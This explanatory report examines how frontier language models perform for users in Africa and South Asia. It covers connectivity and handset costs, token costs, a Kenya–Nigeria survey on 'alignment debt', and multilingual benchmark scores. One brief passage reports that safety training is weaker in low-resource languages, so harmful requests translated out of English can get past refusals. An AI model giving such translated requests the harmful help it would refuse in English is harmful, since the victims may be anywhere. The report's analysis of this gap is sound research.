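# Frontier language models in low-connectivity, low-resource-language settings: the costs to reliability, safety and users

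## What frontier language models assume about their users' conditions

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions, write and translate. Frontier models are the most capable general language models at a given time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. They are far too large for a phone, so companies usually run them in data centres and people reach them over the internet.

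That arrangement suits a person who writes in a language with plenty of text on the web, has a steady and cheap connection, owns a recent phone or laptop and can pay in dollars. Many people in Africa and South Asia lack at least one of these things. Here, a misfit is a gap between the conditions engineers built a system for and the conditions people use it in. A model can still be useful despite a misfit. A nurse with no specialist within a day's travel may gain from a chatbot that makes more mistakes in her language than in English, because her alternative is no advice.

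### The path of one question

Suppose a woman in a village in northern Nigeria wants to know whether to take her feverish child to the clinic. She types the question into a chatbot in Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers.

Her phone does little of the work. It sends the question and displays the reply, so an old smartphone may do, provided that it can still run the app or a modern browser. A basic phone with no internet access cannot open the chatbot at all. (Memory becomes the main limit only when the model has to run on the phone itself.)

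The question then travels by radio to a mast and by cable to a data centre, quite possibly on another continent. A typed question takes up a few kilobytes, which is affordable even on an expensive data plan. Installing the app, sending a photograph of a rash or speaking instead of typing uses far more data, and people who read with difficulty need to speak. The connection also has to hold until the answer arrives. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that power cuts and unstable connections ended online meetings early for some volunteers in Aya, a project in which people around the world wrote training data for a multilingual model.

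In the data centre, a tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. The model takes in and produces text in tokens, and providers charge by the token. Developers fix the tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, usually by giving each of the most common strings of letters in a large sample of text its own token. A common English word tends to get one token, while a Hausa word, which is rarer in the sample, more often breaks into several. The same meaning can therefore take more tokens in Hausa than in English, and so also fill more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

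The model composes its answer one token at a time, and how well it does this in Hausa depends heavily on the text it learned from. Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning that there is little digital text or speech to train on. Peppin and colleagues report that easily available data covers only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and that the amount of data for a language does not track its number of speakers. The woman also can't easily find out whether her language is among those the developer worked on, because developers do not routinely publish such a list.

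Safety training also shapes the reply. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to answer sensitive ones with care, which for a feverish child would mean naming the danger signs and urging a visit to the clinic if they appear. Peppin and colleagues describe most of this work as concentrating on English or on a single language at a time. A model trained this way may or may not behave the same in Hausa.

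Somebody also has to pay for the model. The woman may be using a free version with usage limits. If a clinic or start-up runs the chatbot for her, it typically pays the model's developer by the token, and the large American developers set those prices in dollars. A Nigerian organisation that earns naira therefore needs a way to pay abroad and bears the exchange-rate risk. If the naira loses a third of its value against the dollar, the same bill costs 50% more in naira. This assumption is less strict than the others, because some companies sell consumer subscriptions in local currency in large markets such as India.

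### Who has a signal, and who can use it

ITU (2026), the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026 and that 2 billion do not. An estimated 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal, so missing masts can explain only a small part of the 2 billion. The differences between rich and poor countries are much wider in use, phone ownership and the quality of the network:

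| ITU estimates for 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% | 76% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% | 84% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% | 59% |

GSMA, the association of the world's mobile operators, calls people who live outside mobile broadband coverage the coverage gap, and people who live within it but do not use mobile internet the usage gap. GSMA (2026) counts more than 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet. Of these, 3.1 billion are in the usage gap, which leaves about 300 million in the coverage gap.

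GSMA's 3.4 billion is higher than ITU's 2 billion because GSMA counts as online only people who use a mobile device of their own, whereas ITU counts internet use more broadly. Borrowing accounts for much of the difference. According to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), 9 per cent of the world's population used mobile internet on a shared or borrowed device in 2024. In countries where sharing is common, borrowers use the internet less often and for fewer things than owners do.

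The same pattern is sharper in Africa, where mobile broadband covers 92 per cent of people but only 28 per cent use mobile internet on their own device, according to GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026). The usage gap, the share of people who have coverage but do not use mobile internet on their own device, is therefore eight times the share without coverage. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the share of Africans outside coverage fell from 41 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2024, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points. Part of that growth came from the expansion of coverage itself, because people who gain coverage but do not go online are added to the usage gap. 4G reached 83 per cent of Africans in 2025 and 5G reached 15 per cent, according to Baburajan (2026), in *GSMA Digital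 Africa Index 2026*. These coverage figures show how many people live within range of a network, but not how often it fails.

### What a phone and a gigabyte cost

Lack of a phone keeps more people offline than anything else. GSMA found that 68 per cent of the people in the usage gap in 2024 owned no mobile phone of any kind. In its surveys in low- and middle-income countries, people most often cite the price of a handset as a barrier, followed by a lack of digital skills.

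In 2024, the cheapest internet-enabled handset had a median price of about $54 across low- and middle-income countries. That was 16 per cent of an average month's income, within the 15 to 20 per cent that GSMA treats as affordable. But for the poorest fifth of people in those countries, such a handset cost 44 per cent of a month's income at the end of 2025, and 76 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to later GSMA figures. Many people who do buy a phone still lack the kind of device that chatbot companies expect them to have. In Sub-Saharan Africa, up to 60 per cent of mobile internet users go online with a 3G smartphone or a feature phone, a simpler handset that runs few apps.

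Phones are getting more expensive, partly because of AI. In the first quarter of 2026, memory chips cost more than twice as much as they had two quarters earlier. Their prices then rose another 80 to 90 per cent in the next three months, reaching at least 3.6 times their 2025 level in under a year. GSMA attributes the rise to demand from AI infrastructure and data centres. It had calculated that almost 1.6 billion people who have coverage but do not use it could afford a $30 smartphone, and it now considers that price out of reach. GSMA represents operators, which gain customers when phones are cheap, and its calculation includes people who could afford a phone but would not buy one.

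Worldwide, the median price of a basic mobile data plan fell to 1.2 per cent of average income in 2026, well under the 2 per cent target set by a United Nations commission on broadband. In the least developed countries, the group the United Nations treats as poorest and most vulnerable, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) puts the median at 6.1 per cent. The year before, ITU (2025) found that 130 of 205 economies met the target for mobile data.

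ITU (2025) showed that where data costs more relative to income, fewer people are online, and those who are online use less data. The average mobile subscription uses 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. Price may not be the only cause, because poor countries also have fewer phones and weaker networks.

### Why the shortages coincide

Having little text in a language and having poor internet connections are separate problems. A Nigerian who writes in English uses the language that models handle best but may still lose the signal halfway through an answer, while a Hausa speaker in London probably has a good connection but uses a language with little text. Across countries, though, the two problems tend to occur together. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu et al., 2026) compared countries' numbers of living languages with their internet use and found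 that Papua New Guinea, Nigeria and Chad combine great linguistic diversity with some of the lowest use. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 are low or lower-middle income, compared with only about a third of all countries.

Developers gather most of their training text from the web, where people who are offline contribute nothing, so the models learn little of these people's languages. Companies then offer the models through data centres that the same people struggle to reach. Ahia and colleagues (2021) called the combined lack of data and computing power the "low-resource double bind". The lack of computing power holds back local researchers as well as users. Peppin and colleagues note that in Africa and Southeast Asia, even testing existing models strains researchers' resources, and training a new one takes far more.

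A chatbot that runs in a distant data centre gives its users computing power that they could never buy, but it makes them depend on a connection and on somebody's ability to pay the bill. A small model that runs on the phone would avoid the need for a connection, but Miranda and colleagues point out that performance across many languages improves with a model's size, so the models that fit on a phone tend to be weaker in the very languages whose speakers need them.

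The gap in data may widen if nothing is done. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and they use models to grade other models' output. Both methods work best in languages that models already handle well. Peppin and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. Political instability can also widen the gap. The Burmese team in the Aya project began with 35 motivated volunteers, but its contributions stopped when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

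### How much "Global South" covers

"Global South" is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, whose conditions differ so much that a finding from one may not hold in another. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts internet use in 2025 at 77 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, 70 per cent in the Arab States and 36 per cent in Africa. ITU also gives 159 economies a score out of 100 for the reach and quality of their connections. CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain* (2026) gives Africa's average as 59 and that of Asia and the Pacific as 80, one point above the Americas. The highest and lowest scores are 75 points apart.

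Which region has the least affordable phones depends on the measure. Relative to average income, handsets were least affordable in South Asia in 2024, but for the poorest fifth of people, GSMA singles out Sub-Saharan Africa. Differences within a country can matter as much as differences between regions. In the countries that GSMA surveyed, rural people were on average 29 per cent less likely than city dwellers to own a smartphone, and across low- and middle-income countries women were 14 per cent less likely than men. A trial among urban nurses with smartphones is therefore weak evidence about farmers who share a handset, even in the same country.

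### Four kinds of cost

People who cannot get online miss any benefit a model might have given them. Those who can may face four problems, which are worth separating because they affect different people and need different remedies.

Wrong answers are the most direct problem. A model trained on little text in a language may misread the question or give fluent but false advice. Peppin and colleagues cite many studies in which models did worse in low-resource languages than in well-documented ones. Much of this research tested models that developers have since replaced, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is now.

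At the same price per token, a text that needs twice as many tokens costs about twice as much to process, and an answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long to generate. Users wait longer for these answers, but the organisation that runs the service usually pays the extra cost.

Safeguards can also be weaker in lower-resource languages. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful replies more often in these languages, a result that Peppin and colleagues reproduce. Users may get such replies by accident, but someone with bad intentions can also seek them out by translating a request that the model would decline in English. The victims may then live anywhere and speak any language.

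Finally, users have to do extra work, which Oyemike and colleagues call "alignment debt". The woman with the feverish child might repeat her question in English, ask a neighbour what a word in the reply means, wait for the signal to return and then check the answer with a pharmacist. Accuracy tests and token bills don't measure this work, so researchers who want to measure it have to ask users.

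## What 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria reported

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) analyses 411 responses to a survey that asked AI users in Kenya and Nigeria what goes wrong when they use these tools. The three researchers work at the design firm YUX Design. About half of the people they could score had trouble with language or culture, and 43 per cent had trouble with weak or slow connections. Of all respondents, 84.6 per cent said they check a model's answers elsewhere. The survey is useful evidence of what young, educated, frequent users notice, but it can't show how much of their trouble comes from living in Kenya or Nigeria, because it included nobody in a rich country.

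### From user burden to alignment debt

Oyemike and colleagues attribute alignment debt, the extra work that falls on users, to an AI system that fits poorly with their language, culture, infrastructure, way of working or need for reliable information. (This differs from "alignment" in most AI research, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.) Oyemike and colleagues ask "Who pays to make the system usable?", whereas fairness researchers usually compare a system's error rates across groups of people.

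The idea builds on earlier research into user burden. *Supporting Long-Term Health Monitoring by Reducing User Burden and Enhancing User Benefit* (Suh, 2019) defines user burden as the negative impact that a computing system might have on its user. Suh and three collaborators built the User Burden Scale, a questionnaire of 20 statements about problems such as a system being hard to learn, causing physical pain or costing too much. Users rate each statement from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 80.

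Suh's first list of burdens for the scale included a poor fit with the user's cultural background. The team dropped the one statement about culture after an analysis of 274 people's ratings grouped it statistically with statements about physical discomfort. They then validated the final scale on 375 people, all living in the United States. People in Lagos might have answered a question about cultural fit quite differently. Oyemike and colleagues argue that existing scales miss cultural and linguistic misfit, the effort of checking answers and the difficulty of writing prompts, and they designed their own categories to cover these.

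They also describe burden as a predictor of abandonment, but Suh did not test whether a high score predicts that somebody will later give up a system. Suh's respondents gave an average burden score of 15.38 to a system they had abandoned and 11.21 to one they still used, although burdens on time and social life were higher for systems still in use.

### Which answers count as debt

The survey had 42 questions, in English and French. The authors recruited people through advertisements on X and Facebook and through university, professional and technology networks. Respondents had to be at least 18 and to have used a conversational AI tool. All the data on debt comes from one question, which asked what "challenges and/or concerns" people have with AI tools and let them tick as many answers as they liked. The authors sorted the answers into four types:

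| Type of debt | Answers that count towards it | People with this type |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands my accent or language (29.0%); lacks cultural awareness (21.2%); is biased, or feels judgmental or rude (8.5%) | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger internet signal (29.2%); takes too long to load answers (16.3%) | 43.1% |
| Epistemic (about the reliability of information) | Doesn't list its sources or share its thought process (19.0%); gives wrong answers (9.2%); shares misinformation (8.8%) | 33.8% |
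| Interaction | I struggle with prompting or being understood (about 13%) | 14.0% |

The percentages for single answers match counts out of all 411 respondents, while those for types are out of the 385 people who were scored. Anyone who ticked at least one answer under a type was counted as having that type of debt. Two-thirds of the 385 had one type, 26.8 per cent had two, 5.7 per cent had three and 1.6 per cent had all four.

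Cultural and linguistic debt ranks first partly because respondents had more ways to report it. Bias and rudeness were separate boxes, so four answers count towards it and only one counts towards interaction debt. Among single answers, a weak signal and a misunderstood accent or language are tied at 29 per cent. The language answer also combines two problems, since someone whose phone misrecognises their speech and someone who types in Yoruba and gets a muddled reply would tick the same box.

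Only 9.2 per cent of respondents said that AI tools give wrong answers, about half as many as complained of missing sources. The models may mostly answer these users correctly, which is plausible for educated people writing in English, or the users may not notice the mistakes. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked the answers that respondents received.

Neither infrastructural answer mentions money. Oyemike and colleagues describe respondents who gave up when the data cost more than the answer was worth to them, but the survey doesn't count them. It also records only whether a problem exists, while Suh's scale measures how often it occurs or how bad it is. The survey therefore records the same infrastructural debt for a user who loses the signal once a month as for one who loses it every evening.

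### How 2,327 responses became 385

The survey received 2,327 responses from Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal. Ghana and Senegal were excluded because their samples, 12 and 54 usable respondents, were too small to analyse. Quality checks removed about 1,850 more responses, leaving the 411 from Kenya and Nigeria. These checks covered duplicates, suspected fraud and gibberish, and included a manual review of any survey finished in under six minutes. The paper does not report how many responses each check removed.

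Open surveys advertised on social media attract many junk responses, so discarding a large share of responses is not proof of a mistake. But one of the rules may have excluded genuine respondents. When more than three responses came from the same internet address in rapid succession, the researchers discarded them all. Mobile operators often put many customers behind one address, and most of these respondents used AI on their phones.

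That left 282 people in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. The study excluded 26 of them before scoring: six had ticked only a privacy concern, which the study treats as a separate issue, and 20 had ticked only "Other". Everyone who remained had ticked at least one answer from the table, so the finding that every scored respondent had some alignment debt is true by construction.

The 26 excluded respondents, who ticked only "Other", probably include the satisfied users. Of the full 411, 97.6 per cent reported at least one challenge, so about ten reported none. Those ten must be among the 26, since everyone else named a specific problem. If all 26 are counted as having no debt, the share with some debt falls from 100 to 93.7 per cent, and the share with cultural and linguistic debt falls from 51.9 to 48.7 per cent. Problems remain very common on this count, but one tick was enough to be included. Asking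 people what challenges they have encourages them to name one, and a tick could mean anything from a passing annoyance to a reason to stop using AI.

### Kenya and Nigeria compared

Infrastructural debt was more common in Kenya (47.0 per cent) than in Nigeria (33.9 per cent), as was interaction debt (17.4 per cent compared with 6.1 per cent). The other two types were about equally common in both countries. Oyemike and colleagues conclude that developers should not design for Africa as though it were one place.

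That advice is sensible, but these differences are thin support for it. The Nigerian figure for interaction debt amounts to seven people. The authors also made four comparisons, which raises the odds that one of them looks significant by chance. They corrected for this in their analysis of checking but chose not to do so here. The same correction would lift the p-value for infrastructural debt from 0.023 to 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, while interaction debt would stay below it at 0.024. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.)

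In the Kenyan sample, 61.0 per cent of respondents were aged 18 to 24, compared with 39.5 per cent in the Nigerian sample, and more of the Kenyans worked in technology. Because the survey spread through social networks, who responded depended on who was in those networks, so differences between the samples may not reflect differences between the two countries.

### Who checks the answers

Checking is the only kind of extra work covered by the statistical analysis. Anyone who named at least one outside source counted as a checker, however often they used it. Google was the most common source, named by 64.5 per cent of respondents, followed by academic or other authoritative databases at 24.1 per cent and Wikipedia at 13.9 per cent. Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, so some of these people may be checking one model against another.

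Among people with epistemic debt, 91.5 per cent checked answers, compared with 80.8 per cent of the rest. The difference remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.037). Oyemike and colleagues interpret it as people starting to check after they meet unreliable answers. The reverse is equally possible, since people who check answers are more likely to find the wrong ones. Much of the checking also looks like habit, since four in five people without epistemic debt check anyway.

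The paper argues that people with poor connections may be less able to protect themselves from a model's mistakes, because checking an answer uses data and needs a signal. Among people with infrastructural debt (poor connections), 80.7 per cent checked answers, compared with 87.2 per cent of those without, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.331 after correction). The data are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 14 points lower to about one point higher among people with poor connections. The results section describes the gap as small and non-significant, yet the discussion presents it as a finding that "shows" an unequal capacity to compensate.

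The exclusions are a problem here too. Everyone in the scored sample has some form of debt, so the people without infrastructural debt must all have another kind. For many of them it will be doubt about the answers, and people with that doubt check most. This alone could produce part of the gap. The idea is still plausible, and researchers could test it by recording what users do when the signal drops.

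Oyemike and colleagues also report a "dose-response relationship", a term from medicine for an effect that grows with the size of the dose. People with more types of debt named more sources for checking:

| Types of debt | People | Share who check | Average number of sources | Median number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 254 | 82.3% | 1.48 | 1 |
| Two | 103 | 88.3% | 1.64 | 1 |
| Three | 22 | 95.5% | 1.95 | 1 |
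| Four | 6 | 66.7% | 3.50 | 4 |

The claim rests on Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 0.147, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004) but very weak, since one ranking accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The most dramatic result, that people with all four types consult more than twice as many sources, comes from six people, two of whom do not check at all. The paper also reports the analysis without those six, and the trend is still positive.

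Differences in how people fill in questionnaires could explain the trend equally well. Both measures count ticked boxes, one on a list of problems and the other on a list of sources. People who carefully tick everything that applies would score higher on both than people who tick one box and move on, even if debt had no effect on checking. Comparing these scores with the number of boxes each person ticked on an unrelated question, such as which devices they own, would show how much of the trend comes from this difference.

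### Rewording, waiting and changing language

Written comments in the survey give a better sense than the statistics of the work it takes to use these models. Users reword a question until the model responds to what they meant, avoid a language or dialect that it handles badly, or adopt a more standard tone. They wait for pages to load and retry stalled queries. When the model loses the context of a conversation, they explain it again. The survey does not measure how many people do each of these things or how long it takes them.

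Indian users do similar work. For *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, Khona (2025) asked 40 urban professionals to paste in the last five prompts they had sent to ChatGPT, typing errors included. In many of the 238 prompts collected, users supplied the Indian context themselves, writing "in Mumbai" or "for Indian men" and giving sums in lakhs (hundreds of thousands) and crores (tens of millions). The prompts averaged about 1,080 characters, against 296 in WildChat, a worldwide collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Khona takes the length as a sign that people have to spell out their circumstances. But a few long pasted documents could also raise the average, and professionals at work may write longer prompts than the general public.

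All 238 prompts were in English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, though ChatGPT accepts many Indian languages. Khona set out to study English speakers and found participants through LinkedIn and WhatsApp, so the prompts are weak evidence about Indians who would rather write in Marathi or Tamil. English has a practical advantage for people who can choose. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that several models gave consistently worse answers in Hindi and Swahili than in English, as rated by another model.

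Whether using English counts as a burden depends on why people use it. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) watched 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and a low-resource local Creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. In a survey, 83.3 per cent of the students gave the Creole as their language with friends and 73.8 per cent with family, while Dutch led at university. English led only with AI, where 66.7 per cent preferred it.

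Each student then had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about local food and culture. Both were mostly in English. The average share of messages in the Creole or Spanish rose from 14.9 to 23.6 per cent in the conversation about culture, but the change was not statistically significant. Few of the switches followed a misunderstanding or a reply in the wrong language. Between 89 and 97 per cent came just after the chatbot had asked a new question, but Bush and colleagues had instructed it to end every turn with a question, so almost any switch would come after one.

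These students ordinarily mix languages within a conversation (code-switching), so counting every change of language as repair work would exaggerate the burden. A log of failures can also understate it, because someone who expects a chatbot to be bad at Papiamentu may write in English from the start, and the log will then show no failure. Bush and colleagues suggest this as one reason English dominated. Their chatbot also opened in English, which may have been enough to make students continue in it.

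The organisation that offers a chatbot can do some of this work for its users. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for India's community health workers, known as ASHAs. During a pilot, the system translated "ASHA" in a Hindi question as "hope", the word's ordinary meaning, and replied that it did not know the answer. The developers fixed this by sending the model both the Hindi question and its English translation. Testers also found the bot's Hindi "too pure", so the team changed the translation software.

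Some of these fixes take far more work than others. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes a chatbot called Vet-Bot that failed to recognise the words farmers in Tamil Nadu use for "fever". Its developers tried adding the local words to the model's instructions. For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, another team wrote a glossary that translated Bhojpuri terms into Hindi, which the models handled far better. Hausa and Xhosa had so little support that the team behind PROMPTS, a health messaging service, further trained its own model. In one annotation effort, 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labelling 33,000 samples, in addition to the work of trained annotators. An individual user rewording a question can't do any of this, and a small charity may not be able to afford it.

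### Would users in a rich country say the same?

People everywhere complain that chatbots invent facts and misread prompts. Showing that these problems affect Kenyans and Nigerians more would require asking similar people in, say, Britain or the United States the same questions. Nobody has published that comparison for this survey, but two American studies give a rough idea of what it might show.

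Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at a large American university. Of these, 32 said they rephrase their prompts repeatedly and 31 (86 per cent) said they check answers outside the model, almost the same share as the 84.6 per cent in Kenya and Nigeria. The match may be a coincidence, because an hour's interview and a tick-box survey measure different things. Still, the American figure makes it hard to treat a high rate of checking as a sign that the models suit African users poorly.

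All 15 students who spoke English as a foreign language rephrased their prompts, compared with 17 of the 21 native speakers. But the native speakers were somewhat more likely to check answers outside the model (19 of 21, against 12 of 15). With groups this small, a few people could reverse either result. If the pattern holds, users have to work harder to be understood when a model fits their language poorly, while educated users check answers whatever language they grew up with.

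AI systems also serve some people in rich countries poorly. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States about voice recognition, the software that turns speech into text or commands. When it failed, 82.8 per cent repeated themselves and 49.8 per cent stopped using it. Of the 129 people asked in more detail, 71.3 per cent spoke more slowly and 59.7 per cent changed their words. Some blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said one person in Atlanta. The study included no speakers of mainstream American English, so it too lacks a comparison group.

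Together with the Kenyan and Nigerian answers, these studies suggest that some of the four types of debt are tied more closely to national wealth than others. Doubts about accuracy and trouble with prompts seem to be common wherever people use chatbots. How often people are misunderstood because of their language or accent depends on how well developers have covered it, so some Americans are in a similar position to some Nigerians. Infrastructural debt is the type most likely to be heavier in poor countries, given the gaps in network quality and the price of data, but neither American study offers a comparison for it.

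Alignment debt measures burdens but not benefits. A student who spends ten minutes rewording a question and checking the reply may still save an hour. While developing the burden scale, Suh kept meeting people who continued to use a burdensome system because they gained from it, and so built a second, 25-item scale to measure benefit. Oyemike and colleagues have no equivalent scale, though they accept that their respondents use AI because it gives them value despite the misfit. Of the respondents, 79.3 per cent use it every day.

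Models can also reduce the extra work of using a second language. Nine of the 15 non-native speakers in the American interviews defended their use of AI by saying that it puts them on a more equal footing with native speakers. One, whose first language is Burmese, told Viana and colleagues that before AI, people in Burma who had good ideas but no English could not express them to the wider academic world. Another used a model to prepare for opening a bank account, and needed it less as their English improved.

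Oyemike and colleagues know that their sample is unusual. Of their respondents, 95.4 per cent were under 35, 84.9 per cent had studied beyond secondary school and 27.0 per cent used a paid version of an AI tool. They argue that this makes their figures conservative, because people less well placed to use AI probably have more problems. This is convincing for connection problems, since poorer and rural users tend to have weaker signals and older phones. It is also likely to be true of language problems, because the survey was available only in English and French, which largely excluded people comfortable in neither.

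For the other two types the argument is weaker. Frequent users run into more problems because they use the tools more, and it takes some experience to object that a chatbot gives no sources. A farmer who asks his first question in Hausa and believes a wrong answer would report no problem. The number of complaints could therefore fall as the harm rises. This matters for the paper's proposal that governments, before buying an AI service, should make vendors report the expected burden on users. If vendors measured that burden by asking for complaints, a bad system would look best among the people least able to spot its mistakes.

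## How accurate the models are in low-resource languages

The survey answers from Kenya and Nigeria record only the mistakes that users noticed. To measure how often a model is wrong, researchers give it questions with known answers, and they ask the same questions in each language to compare them. On a large exam-style test in early 2026, leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 93 to 94 per cent of questions correctly in English, 84 to 89 per cent in Hausa and 77 to 88 per cent in Igbo. The gap with English has almost closed for Hindi and is small for many other widely spoken Asian languages. It remains widest for African languages with little text online.

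### How to build the same test in many languages

IrokoBench, which Adelani and colleagues released in 2024, is a set of existing English tests that human translators put into more than a dozen African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Its three parts are deciding whether one sentence follows from another, solving school-level mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

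In one of the mathematics problems, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out that she earns $18 a day. A program checks the model's number, and the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. Since the sums are the same in every language, a lower score in Hausa than in English should come from the language.

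AfroBench (Ojo and colleagues, 2025) combines IrokoBench with other datasets and covers 15 tasks and 64 African languages. Few of those languages have data for every task, so a language's average score depends partly on which tasks are available for it. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) report in *AFRILANGTUTOR* that OpenAI's GPT models lead the AfroBench ranking.

Global-MMLU, from the research group Cohere Labs, covers 42 languages including English. It extends MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Human translation of every question into every language would be expensive, so Cohere Labs combined machine translation with human translation and correction.

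Researchers usually report the gap between languages in percentage points, which can make it look smaller than it is. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.4 per cent in English and 88.8 per cent in Hausa. The gap is only 5.6 points, but the model gave twice as many wrong answers in Hausa. Guessing also hides part of the gap, because a model that guessed every answer at random would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. If a model guesses at random on every such question it can't otherwise answer, a three-point gap in scores means a four-point gap in the share of questions it can answer without guessing.

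Chance also affects scores more on small tests. The mathematics part of IrokoBench has 250 questions per language, so a score of 80 per cent could be five points too high or too low.

### Scores in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in February, lists Global-MMLU scores by language for Anthropic's own models and two competitors:

| Percentage correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
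|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Average of 14 mid-resource languages | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Nepali | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| Sinhala | 88.1 | 89.5 | 92.2 | 90.0 |
| Swahili | 87.0 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Amharic | 86.7 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Hausa | 84.1 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.9 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
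| Chichewa | 78.8 | 81.3 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Igbo | 76.7 | 80.8 | 88.1 | 85.3 |

In the South Asian languages Sinhala and Nepali, every model scores within five points of its English result. The Southeast Asian languages on the test (Indonesian, Malay, Filipino and Vietnamese) have no separate scores, but they are in the mid-resource group, which averages two to three points below English. The choice of model matters most in the lowest-scoring languages, such as Igbo, where Gemini 3 Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more than 11 points, compared with only 1.5 in English.

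Anthropic ran these tests itself, although a competitor's model came first in every language. The models also did different amounts of "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. On a sample of English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 thinking tokens per question, compared with 246 for Sonnet 4.6 and 127 for GPT-5.2 Pro, so the extra thinking may account for part of Gemini's lead. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global-MMLU with thinking at its maximum than with it switched off. An organisation that turns thinking off to save money would therefore probably get lower scores than those in the table.

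Models have come closest to their English accuracy in India's largest languages. Anthropic also used MILU, a test in ten Indian languages and English that draws on Indian exams and includes questions about local history, festivals and law. Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8 per cent in Hindi, above its 91.7 in English. It scored 90.9 in Bengali, 88.8 in Tamil and 87.0 in Malayalam, its weakest language on the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0 in English and at least 91.3 in every Indian language.

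These gaps used to be wider. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a machine-translated version of MMLU and reported 85.5 per cent in English, 78.5 in Swahili, 72.2 in Nepali and 62.0 in Telugu. Even that was a large advance. The blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models* points out that GPT-4 did better in nearly every language tested than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had done in English. By early 2026, the gap with English for OpenAI's models had narrowed from 13.3 to 2.8 points in Nepali and from 7.0 to 4.4 in Swahili. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different translations.

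Progress has been less even in the languages that are furthest behind. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the Yoruba score rose from 73.2 to 80.3 per cent and the Hausa score from 78.8 to 84.1, but the Igbo score fell from 77.9 to 76.7. Anthropic allowed Sonnet 4.5 less thinking, which may explain some of the gains and makes the fall in Igbo more surprising.

The test itself may also make the gap look smaller. English scores hardly differ between these models, probably because they are all close to the highest achievable score, which is below 100% because the official MMLU answer key contains errors. Once English scores can't rise, any improvement in another language narrows the gap, so a harder test might widen it again.

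Newer models have raised the average further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives an average of 94.0 per cent across the 42 languages, about what Opus 4.6 scored in English alone. The low-resource languages must have improved too. The 12 that Anthropic classed as low-resource in February must have averaged at least 91.5 per cent, unless the other 30 averaged more than 95. One language could still have a much lower score, because a single language 16 points behind the rest would lower the average by only 0.4 points.

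Averages are also high in outside testing. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a shorter version of the test in 16 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Burmese, Swahili and Yoruba. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on the company's *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* in spring 2026, with 93.2 per cent.

Many people use models weaker than the best one available. In 2025, Anthropic's developer guide *Multilingual support* listed test scores for five Claude models, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The scores ranged from 80.1 to 96.7 per cent in Hindi and from 46.1 to 78.9 per cent in Yoruba. A charity that chooses a weaker model to save money may lose far more accuracy in Yoruba than in Hindi.

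### Why some languages lag

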